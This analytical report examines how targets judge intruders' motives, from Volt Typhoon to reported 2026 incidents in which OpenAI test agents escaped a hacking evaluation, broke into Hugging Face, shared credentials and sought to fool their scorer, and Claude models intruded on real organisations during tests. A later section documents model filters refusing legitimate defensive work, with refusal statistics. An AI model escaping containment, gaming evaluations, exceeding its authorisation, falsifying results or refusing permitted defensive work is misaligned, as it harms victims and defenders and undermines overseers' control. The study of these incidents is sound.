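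Recent methods leave even less evidence. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) summarises findings by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen. Volt Typhoon routed its most sensitive intrusions through chains of hijacked routers and servers. In the early chains, it used each device for a single session and then restored it to its original state. It also began to attack the systems that companies use to manage their whole networks. An intruder in such a system doesn't have to move from machine to machine, so defenders have fewer chances to notice it.

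Buchanan and Cunningham list clues that an intruder may be preparing an attack. The intruder may have broken in during a crisis or just before one, or made so little effort to hide that it probably meant to use its access at once. It may run small tests, or exchange more messages than usual with the code it has planted. An intrusion into industrial control equipment is also more likely to be preparation for an attack than spying. None of these clues is conclusive, and even an honest intruder cannot remove the doubt. It would lose access to the networks it has entered if it revealed them, and the target has no reason to believe a promise only to watch, because the same access would still allow an attack later.

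### What Volt Typhoon's targets reveal

Despite these difficulties, CISA, the NSA and the FBI judged with "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure, and they feared it would do so in a crisis or war with the United States. They said its choice of targets and its behaviour were not consistent with traditional espionage.

Most of the victims the agencies had identified were in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were on Guam, a US island in the western Pacific. Once inside, the group did little except study the network and renew its stolen passwords. It probably copied one victim's password database from three servers over four years. The agencies saw signs that it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. Security companies reported that it did not take other data. It also tried manufacturers' default passwords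 on control equipment. In one confirmed case it reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

Some of these grounds are stronger than others. A spy would also want to stay hidden for years, keep its passwords current and delete records, so that behaviour fits either purpose. The lack of theft is much better evidence, because a spy's job is to take information. Suppose that nine in ten saboteurs, but only one in ten spies, would leave a victim's documents alone for years. An observer who began with even odds and saw no theft would then be 90% sure that the intruder was preparing sabotage. The attempts on control equipment also suggest sabotage, but the choice of utilities is not wholly separate evidence, since anyone who wants to reach such equipment has to target organisations that have it.

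What an intruder takes can reveal as much about its purpose as what it leaves behind. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tracks a group that it considers closely linked to Volt Typhoon. According to press coverage reposted by SoylentNews, Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, said that nothing the group took from American utilities in 2025 was useful as intellectual property and that all of it was useful for disruption. Dragos benefits from alarm about such attacks because it sells protection against them, but Lee's claim is specific enough for anyone with the same evidence to check.

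The choice of target is weaker evidence of planned sabotage for some of the group's other victims. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that most targets of the relay network were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen interprets this as preparation to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. But a spy would also look for military secrets in these places, and Help Net Security lists data theft among the uses of the relay network. The choice of target is stronger evidence of sabotage when the target has little worth stealing, which is more often true of a water utility than of a defence contractor.

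China denies responsibility. In *Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated Chinese cybersecurity bodies' claim that Volt Typhoon is an international ransomware group, meaning criminals who lock computers and demand payment. China's virus-response centre identified the group as Dark Power and claimed that US intelligence had pressured a Western security company, ThreatMon, into withdrawing a report on it. The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims* reports that ThreatMon rejected this account. The Chinese explanation also fits Volt Typhoon's behaviour poorly, since a ransomware group would earn nothing by staying silent for five years.

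Chinese officials may have privately admitted that China was behind the Volt Typhoon intrusions. Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. According to the report, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a secret meeting in December 2024. Their remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as an admission. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), the ministry called the story disinformation and accused the United States of attacking China's infrastructure.

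If the American account is right, the choice of target shows what the access is for, but not whether China is hostile or security-seeking in the sense used here. A state that only wants to be safe may prepare to sabotage a stronger rival's power grid in order to deter it, and the United States prepared to do something similar to Iran. To use invented figures, if 60% of hostile states and 40% of security-seeking ones would keep such footholds in a powerful rival's utilities, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and an observer who began with even odds should end up 60% confident that China is hostile. The real ratio is probably also much lower than the one that separates saboteurs from spies. The American utilities are in danger either way, because even a purely deterrent foothold is meant to be used if deterrence fails.

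China's Ministry of State Security has made a similar accusation against the United States. It said the NSA had broken into China's national time centre, and warned that damage to the centre's facilities could have disrupted communications, finance and power (Fortune, 2025). The ministry based its argument on the harm an intruder could have done, whereas the American agencies also relied on what Volt Typhoon did and did not do once inside, which is better evidence of purpose.

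### What Buchanan's critics dispute

Jon Lindsay, another reviewer in the roundtable, accepts that targets struggle to tell spying from sabotage but doubts that this leads to war. A state that tries to sabotage a network and fails exposes its methods and can no longer use them to spy. Because long-term access is so valuable for intelligence, the state will often prefer to keep spying. Lindsay also cites war games by Jacquelyn Schneider in which American officials and military personnel avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because they seemed too weak. He adds that each side in the Cold War learned through espionage what the other cared about, which may have helped them avoid more damaging contests.

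If Lindsay's argument is correct, a target that discovers a foothold can respond less urgently, because even a hostile intruder may have good reason not to use it. But the target still cannot tell whether the intruder is hostile.

Buchanan agreed in his reply that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but he thought the wider evidence was mixed. In 1998, American officials who discovered intruders in military networks feared that Iraq was preparing a crippling attack. The intruders were three teenagers and a 20-year-old, hacking for fun. When Russian hackers spied on unclassified American networks around the same time, the deputy defence secretary told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". Neither mistake led to a conflict. Buchanan fears that a similar mistake will happen during an existing crisis, when leaders may show less restraint.

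Later work has not settled the disagreement. Buchanan and Cunningham studied how such a mistake might happen between the United States and China. They concluded that the risk cannot be dismissed, but they concede that their evidence could also support the opposite view. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Jervis argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. The stakes are highest for networks that serve nuclear weapons. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), Acton warns that a nuclear-armed state could mistake spying for an attack on its deterrent.

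Kello and Nina Kollars criticise the book for concentrating on states. Kello's example is the teenage hackers of 1998. Kollars adds that a target is often unsure how far a hacker is acting for a government, which may make the target more reluctant to retaliate. Buchanan welcomes research on other kinds of hacker but replies that states have powers no individual can match, such as secret partnerships with telephone companies.

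Slayton's main objection is that states rarely break into networks only to protect their own. The United States and Israel attacked Iran's centrifuges to stop it from getting a nuclear weapon, and Chinese industrial spies are after economic and sometimes military advantage. An observer should therefore not assume that a typical intruder is a defender, even if some are. Slayton also warns that officials who describe cyberspace as favouring attackers are often asking for more money and authority, and that security companies profit from fear. Buchanan replied that a security dilemma depends on what policymakers believe, whether or not they are right. This is a fair defence of his theory, but an observer judging an intrusion still has to allow for the interests of those who describe it.

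### When the intruder is an AI agent

An AI agent might carry its plans into the target's network, where the target could capture them, whereas a human spy's plans are out of the target's reach. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggests that defenders could question a captured agent or run it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no harm) to learn whether and when it would do damage. He reports no experiment testing this.

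The defenders learn little unless they capture the part of the agent that makes decisions. The most capable models run in data centres, so an attacker might leave only a small program on the target's machine to carry out commands from a model elsewhere. Analysts who took that program apart would learn little more than they do from ordinary malware.

If the defenders do capture the whole agent and it does no damage in 300 simulated crises, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that it would do damage in no more than about 1% of such crises. But the rule covers only situations like the ones they simulated. An agent waiting for a coded order from its operator would pass all 300 tests, and one that could recognise a sandbox might too. Questioning the agent is no more reliable, because its operator may have given it a cover story or told it nothing except to keep its access open.

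Lohn's own main reservation is that a test measures what the agent would do with its present instructions, and the operator may be able to change them or replace the agent with a more aggressive one. A peaceful result is therefore reassuring only if such updates would be difficult. They might be difficult on a network with no outside connection, but Lohn advises defenders to assume that they are trivial. He therefore expects such tests to be more useful for investigating an intrusion afterwards than for giving warning.

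A test can therefore give stronger evidence that an agent is there to do damage than that it is not. Suppose 10% of intruding agents are there to do damage and the rest are there to spy. Half of the agents sent to do damage already carry an order to do so when the defenders catch them, and the other half would receive it later. Suppose also that 1% of the spying agents carry such an order, perhaps as a contingency. If the defenders find an order, the likelihood ratio is 50, and the probability that the agent was there to do damage rises from 10% to about 85%. If they find none, it falls only to about 5%.

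A state could make its defensive agent more likely to look harmless by building it without tools for altering or deleting files, giving it no way to receive updates, and setting a date on which it erases itself. A test that found no harmful behavior would then be stronger evidence that the agent was harmless. But the target could check these limits only after catching the agent, and the state could still send a different agent through the same vulnerability. Without updates, the operator also couldn't correct the agent if it made a mistake.

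Even a perfect test of the agent might not reveal the aims of the state behind it. Kollars's doubt about how far a hacker acts for a government also applies to AI agents, which sometimes do things their operators never intended. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A government whose agents did this could truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but the target would have little reason to believe it.

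AI may also weaken the first step of Buchanan's argument, which depends on attacks needing long preparation. Lohn reasons that if agents could break in and prepare an attack within hours, states would have less need to establish footholds in advance, while long-term spying would be at least as valuable as it is now. A foothold discovered in peacetime would then be more likely to belong to a spy. But the target would be little safer, because the spy could turn to sabotage within hours, and the defenders would have only that long to notice.

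## OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems, July 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face and spent about two and a half days in its systems. Hugging Face shut them out before it knew whose they were or what they were trying to do. The agents were OpenAI's, and had escaped from a test environment where the company was measuring how well its models could hack. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the intrusion. OpenAI later let outside researchers read the agents' written reasoning, so it is possible to compare what Hugging Face saw with what the agents were trying to do.

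### Two investigations of one intrusion

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program and has to exploit a particular flaw in it. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Most of the intruding agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

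| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 July | Restarts the test after a pause; some agents reach the internet | |
| 10 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials exposed online and share them | |
| 11–13 July | Does not detect the intrusion | Detects the intruders and locks them out |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion, author unknown |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
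| 19 July | Receives an alert about agents in its own systems, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | Confirms that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report, on the same day as the outside researchers | |

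On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether an unknown attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared credentials and discovered that the attacker was OpenAI's own agents. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but neither company identified the agents from their behaviour.

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Most of what is known about the agents' motives comes from their 2026 paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

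### What Hugging Face could see

By 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. The intruder had entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials for cloud services and internal clusters (groups of linked machines), and moved between clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model the system used or who was running it, and it suggested no motive in its disclosure.

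In ETN's Finnish news report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls that the security team first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon realised that the attacker was not an ordinary human. But recognising the intruder as an AI system didn't reveal its purpose, since criminals and states can run agents too.

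The number of events was also a poor guide. If people had taken 17,000 actions, it would have suggested a large team with a strong interest in the company. Agents can easily take that many, and these ones copied each other's methods, so thousands of similar actions might follow from a single decision.

Some of the agents' behaviour suggested worse motives than they had. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary network diagnostics. Activity also fell sharply on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Wijk and colleagues believe that an unexpected outside process killed many of the agents at once, but a responder might have thought that the intruder had got what it came for or had gone into hiding.

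Some of what looks like weeks of preparation for the July intrusion may have been the work of separate agents that each thought Hugging Face might have something they needed. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) describes independent findings that OpenAI's agents had used two compromised accounts to send malformed files to Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report also mentions visits to Hugging Face in May by agents with unrelated tasks, including one that was looking for a missing protein database file. OpenAI found no evidence that a set of Hugging Face tokens its agents used later that month was connected with the July intrusion.

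The files the intruders chose were a better clue. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym. In a technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation", but by then it knew that the agents had come from an OpenAI test. Otherwise, it might have suspected an ordinary criminal, because the solutions to a hacking test can be working attacks on real software. The agents had also downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for the company's internal network and messaging system, which would interest almost any intruder.

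Hugging Face had better records than most victims would. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, according to an excerpt of the timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company could see from these logs what the agents did, but it had to infer why.

### What OpenAI's records added

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

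Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw the agent is told to use. To pass, an agent has to submit a secret string, which it is supposed to obtain by exploiting that flaw. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the string without exploiting the flaw, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had done this. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find clues in records of other test runs stored at Hugging Face.

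Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about the scorer rather than the answers to the test. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 in credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

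The agents' conduct supports this conclusion. They could already calculate the secret strings, so a stolen answer key would have been of limited use. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs. It seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as looking for test solutions, as Hugging Face did in its timeline. This description differs mostly in emphasis, because most of the agents had both goals. The difference also matters little to Hugging Face, because the agents would have entered its systems for either reason.

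The agents mistakenly believed that OpenAI's scorer read transcripts. In fact, they could have passed by submitting the strings they had calculated. Observers often infer an intruder's purpose from what it stands to gain, but that method would have failed here because the agents had nothing to gain from the information they were looking for.

The agents knew that they had no permission. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. A few showed some restraint. One refused to join what it recognised as malicious activity, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But more than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

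Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts because they could not read millions of words of reasoning themselves. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made their summaries too charitable. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled them.

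The evidence was incomplete, though probably not by enough to change the main finding. The transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and OpenAI chose what to redact from the published report. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications the researchers found were small tests, and they found no sign that agents had tampered with their own reasoning. The agents also wrote openly about cheating, which is some evidence that they were not hiding their aims.

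More importantly, the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, such as destroying Hugging Face's data if that had seemed likely to help them pass. The finding explains only why they entered Hugging Face's systems.

### Why Hugging Face was right to treat it as an attack

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits the evidence from OpenAI's records. But the agents weren't security-seeking, because they broke in to gain something, not to protect themselves or anyone else. They didn't intend to harm Hugging Face, but they were willing to exploit it, which is enough to make an agent hostile. An observer who judged them hostile would have been right, even if it mistook them for a thief or a spy.

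Hugging Face responded by closing the flaws, removing the intruder's access, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. It also reported the intrusion to the police. It didn't know the intruder's motive, but most of these steps would have been sensible whatever the motive was. Suppose misuse of the access would be 100 times as bad for Hugging Face as having to clear out the intruder. Hugging Face should then act if it thinks the chance of misuse is above 1%, and nothing in its logs could have brought its estimate that low.

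The access was also dangerous regardless of what the agents wanted. They posted working credentials where hundreds of other agents could find them, and copied some private data into public repositories, partly in encrypted form. Other agents did reuse leftover access inside OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key and other tools that earlier agents had left there, and used them to regain administrator access. If Hugging Face had trusted the first intruders, it would also have been trusting anyone who later found what they left.

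A target that waits to learn an intruder's motive may respond too late. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, but it took until 20 July to discover whose they were. Hugging Face could limit the damage in the meantime because it did not need to know their motive first. Its responders also had to work without the commercial AI models they tried first, which refused to analyse the attack.

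### Blame, retaliation and trust

One objection is that this reasoning applies only to the first few days. Once a target has secured its systems, it has to decide whom to blame, whether to strike back and whom to trust, and the intruder's purpose seems to matter for all three decisions.

An intruder's purpose matters most clearly when the target is deciding whether to retaliate. On 16 July, Hugging Face had no good target for a counter-attack. The agents had been working through a hijacked application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and had stored files in a stranger's account on another service. Attacking the machines visible in the logs would have hit other victims. After 20 July, Hugging Face knew that the agents belonged to a company willing to help it investigate, and the two worked together. If a rival had sent the agents to steal data, cooperation would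 have been a mistake. A target has to close off an intruder's access at once, but it can put off retaliation until it knows more.

Blame depends more on the people involved than on the agents. If OpenAI's staff had ordered the intrusion, they would have been responsible for a deliberate attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and no evidence has emerged that anyone ordered the intrusion. Blame then depends on whether OpenAI was careless, and the agents' motive does little to settle that.

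Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders traced a scan of its research network to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using the software store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but advised that the run did not have to stop. The scan was weak evidence of trouble, since scanning is expected in a hacking test, but the messages and the route out of the test environment were much stronger evidence.

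California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that he alleges inadequate testing and safeguards, and accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

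The agents' purpose helps in judging how far to trust such agents in future, but it isn't very reassuring. Avoiding making enemies wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the agents had nothing against it. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that they used the company as a shortcut to completing their test. Any organisation that might hold something useful to an agent with an impossible task faces the same risk. High enough penalties may deter a thief, but an agent that ignores the harm it does to others has to be retrained or contained.

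Hugging Face could not establish the purpose alone, and OpenAI's word was weak evidence by itself. Letting outsiders examine the transcripts made OpenAI's explanation more credible, because they could have found incriminating evidence. But the outsiders still depended on OpenAI for their data, and someone targeted by a less cooperative developer would have had only the developer's word. Even a developer with good intentions would also need better control of its agents. The California complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped from its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours.

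### Three intrusions by Claude

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Each model was looking for a secret hidden in a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

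Anthropic informed its partner and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion. If they had examined their logs, they would have struggled to work out what had happened.

The first organisation had a website whose name matched that of a fictional company in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The organisation could reasonably have suspected an ordinary data thief, and had no way to know that the attacker had confused it with an invented company. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two of them, it did so because it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

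In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour, including a security company's malware scanner. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. When Claude published the package, it did not know the company existed and believed the registry was part of the simulation. To the company, though, this might have looked like an attack planned against it from the beginning, perhaps by someone who wanted to disable its defences.

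The third case involved an unreleased research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the company as real and unconnected with the test. Anthropic considers this the most encouraging behaviour of the three cases but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The company would have seen only a break-in followed by inactivity, which could also have come from an attacker that had found what it wanted or was saving its access for later.

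## AI models that refused to help defenders

An AI model that receives a request about hacking has to judge whether the person asking wants to attack a system or protect one, usually from the text of the request alone. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some of the most capable commercial models refused to help the people investigating the intrusion.

### The blocked log analysis

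Hugging Face's responders wanted a language model to reconstruct the intrusion from the log of the intruders' actions, a job that would have taken them days by hand. They first tried leading commercial models hosted by their providers, but the providers' safety filters blocked the log because it was full of real attack commands and code for exploiting flaws. Hugging Face wrote that these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

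The company did not name the models until its technical report of 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they were Claude Opus and Claude Fable, both made by Anthropic, and their filters treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the same two models.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no provider's filter applies. With GLM-5.2's help, the responders finished in hours, and they also used it to decode the intruders' hidden messages. Noze reports that a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets in this traffic, so without the decoding Hugging Face would have had a very incomplete list of stolen credentials. Running the model in-house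 also kept those credentials from leaving the company.

The filters' mistake is understandable, because a thief who had the log could also have asked a model to explain the exploits in it, in order to reuse them. Hugging Face could have proved that the machines in the log were its own, but the filters had no way to check this.

### Refusals in a student defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same mistake on a larger scale. It analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Since all the requests came from defenders, the paper counted every refusal as an error.

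| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation | 50.0% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
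| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

"Attack vocabulary" means any of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Requests containing one of these words were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. But the published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained one, and that these accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refusals had some other cause.

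To find out what predicts a refusal, Campbell and colleagues trained several classifiers to guess from a request's features whether a model had refused it. They scored each classifier by how often it would rate a random refused request as more likely to be refused than a random answered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. Another used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and scored 0.827. Refused requests also resembled one another. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request were also refused, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one.

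Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how closely a request resembles harmful content, not to particular words. The evidence supports the claim about words, but the scores make that support look stronger than it is, because a word that appears in 5% of requests cannot predict most refusals, even if it strongly affects the requests that contain it. The claim about harmful content is a hypothesis, since the classifier shows that refused requests have something in common but not what it is.

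Surprisingly, models refused defenders more often when they said they had permission. Campbell and colleagues tested whether the claim was responsible by having a language model rewrite these requests without it, keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which removes most of the gap between requests with and without a claim. In one example, a user preparing for a "cybersecurity competition try-out" asked for help writing a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused, but it gave a full answer when the rewritten request called this a "cybersecurity challenge".

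This is better evidence than the raw comparison because the tasks stay the same. But the difference is only about ten requests, and the rewritten request in the published example still mentions a challenge, so the rewriting did not fully remove the excuse. The 50% figure for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation is even weaker evidence, since it appears to rest on five refusals out of ten.

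The refusal rates are also uncertain. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched the answers for set phrases. Some phrases were clear refusals, such as "I can't help", but others, such as "potentially malicious", might appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they classed 35% as refusals, while the program classed 50%. Given how often the two agreed, about a third of the answers the program flagged were not refusals. These errors may have inflated the rate for malware analysis in particular. The 43.8% rate for system hardening may come from very few requests. The paper does not give the number in each category, but 7 refusals out of 16 would produce that rate.

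The study has two further limits. Its sample contains no attackers, so it measures only false alarms, and a model that helped every attacker could still get a perfect score. The three models also date from 2024, and the evidence about current ones is mostly anecdotal. At Hugging Face, filters blocked log analysis, the one task the older models never refused, possibly because Hugging Face submitted far more attack code than a student's question would contain. Providers now also run separate filters around their models. OpenAI distinguishes blocks by its own system from refusals by the model, and customers may encounter either.

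Some newer filters have been very cautious. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and Anthropic's filters passed the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer.

Mistaken refusals may do more damage when the defender is an AI agent. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused question or do the work by hand, but an agent may skip the step and report the job as done. The agent's operator has probably also told it that it is an authorised security agent, and such statements seemed to increase refusals. The researchers did not test any agents, so this is a prediction.

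### How many blocked requests are hostile

A filter can catch nearly every attacker and still block mostly defenders. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 security requests, 100 (1%) are hostile. A filter that stops 95% of the hostile requests and 12.2% of the rest, the rate in the competition, would block 95 requests from attackers and about 1,208 from defenders. Only about 7% of the blocked requests would be hostile.

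The filter blocks 95% of attackers and 12.2% of defenders, a respectable likelihood ratio of nearly 8. But defenders outnumber attackers by 99 to 1, so most of the requests it blocks come from defenders. For half of the blocked requests to be hostile, the filter would have to block fewer than 1% of defenders while still catching 95% of attackers.

The 12.2% is the only figure in the example that comes from data, and it may be too high for ordinary security questions, which are less likely to involve attack code than those in a live competition. The filter may still be useful, since only 5 of the roughly 8,700 requests it lets through are hostile. It blocks about 13 defenders for each attacker it stops. That is worthwhile if the attackers could do serious harm and the defenders lose only a few minutes, but a defender may lose much more than that during an intrusion.

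### Claimed and verified authorisation

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) might increase refusals. The statement may make the model more likely to treat the request as sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often falsely claim to have permission to get around its restrictions. The researchers regard either as a failure to take authorisation into account.

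But a model may be right to be suspicious of claims of authorisation. Only about one in twenty of the students mentioned authorisation. Nobody has measured how often attackers do, but if one in five did, they would be about four times as likely as the students to make the claim, and a model would be right to become more suspicious when it saw one. Whatever the rate, anyone can type the claim, so it can't be good evidence of innocence.

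Verification makes it harder to pose as a defender. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes in which defenders who prove their identity get fewer refusals. OpenAI's reason, given in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), is that the risk depends on who is using the model and how, as well as on the model itself. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak.

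According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI checks an individual's government ID and other signs of trustworthiness, such as the condition of the device. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* adds that approval depends on the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could improve security more widely. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

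Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access. The lowest covers incident response and malware analysis. Individuals need photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give a business registration number. The middle level adds penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and writing exploits. It is open only to organisations that can document their security work, for example with a professional accreditation. In-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The highest level is for testing critical infrastructure such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

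These checks are much better at confirming who is asking than whether that person has permission for a particular job. A verified tester can still lie about whether a client has agreed to a test. OpenAI and Anthropic could check with the client each time, but this would be slow, and their published rules rely mainly on the applicant's word. Verification does give them someone to hold responsible. Anthropic generally requires the programme's members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

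In the example of 10,000 requests, suppose that 60% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers pass verification, that each person sends one request, and that the provider switches off the filter for verified users. The filter would then block about 483 defenders, all of them unverified, instead of 1,208, and would still stop 93 of the 100 attackers. An unverified request would be more likely to be hostile than before (2.4% instead of 1%), for the same reason that an unverified scan would be.

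### Defenders without standing and stolen identities

Many unverified defenders can't easily prove their standing. Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest level of access. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof can reach the middle level only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, which depends on the country it works in, something an honest defender can't do much about. This includes the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access, as an earlier version of Anthropic's rules explains.

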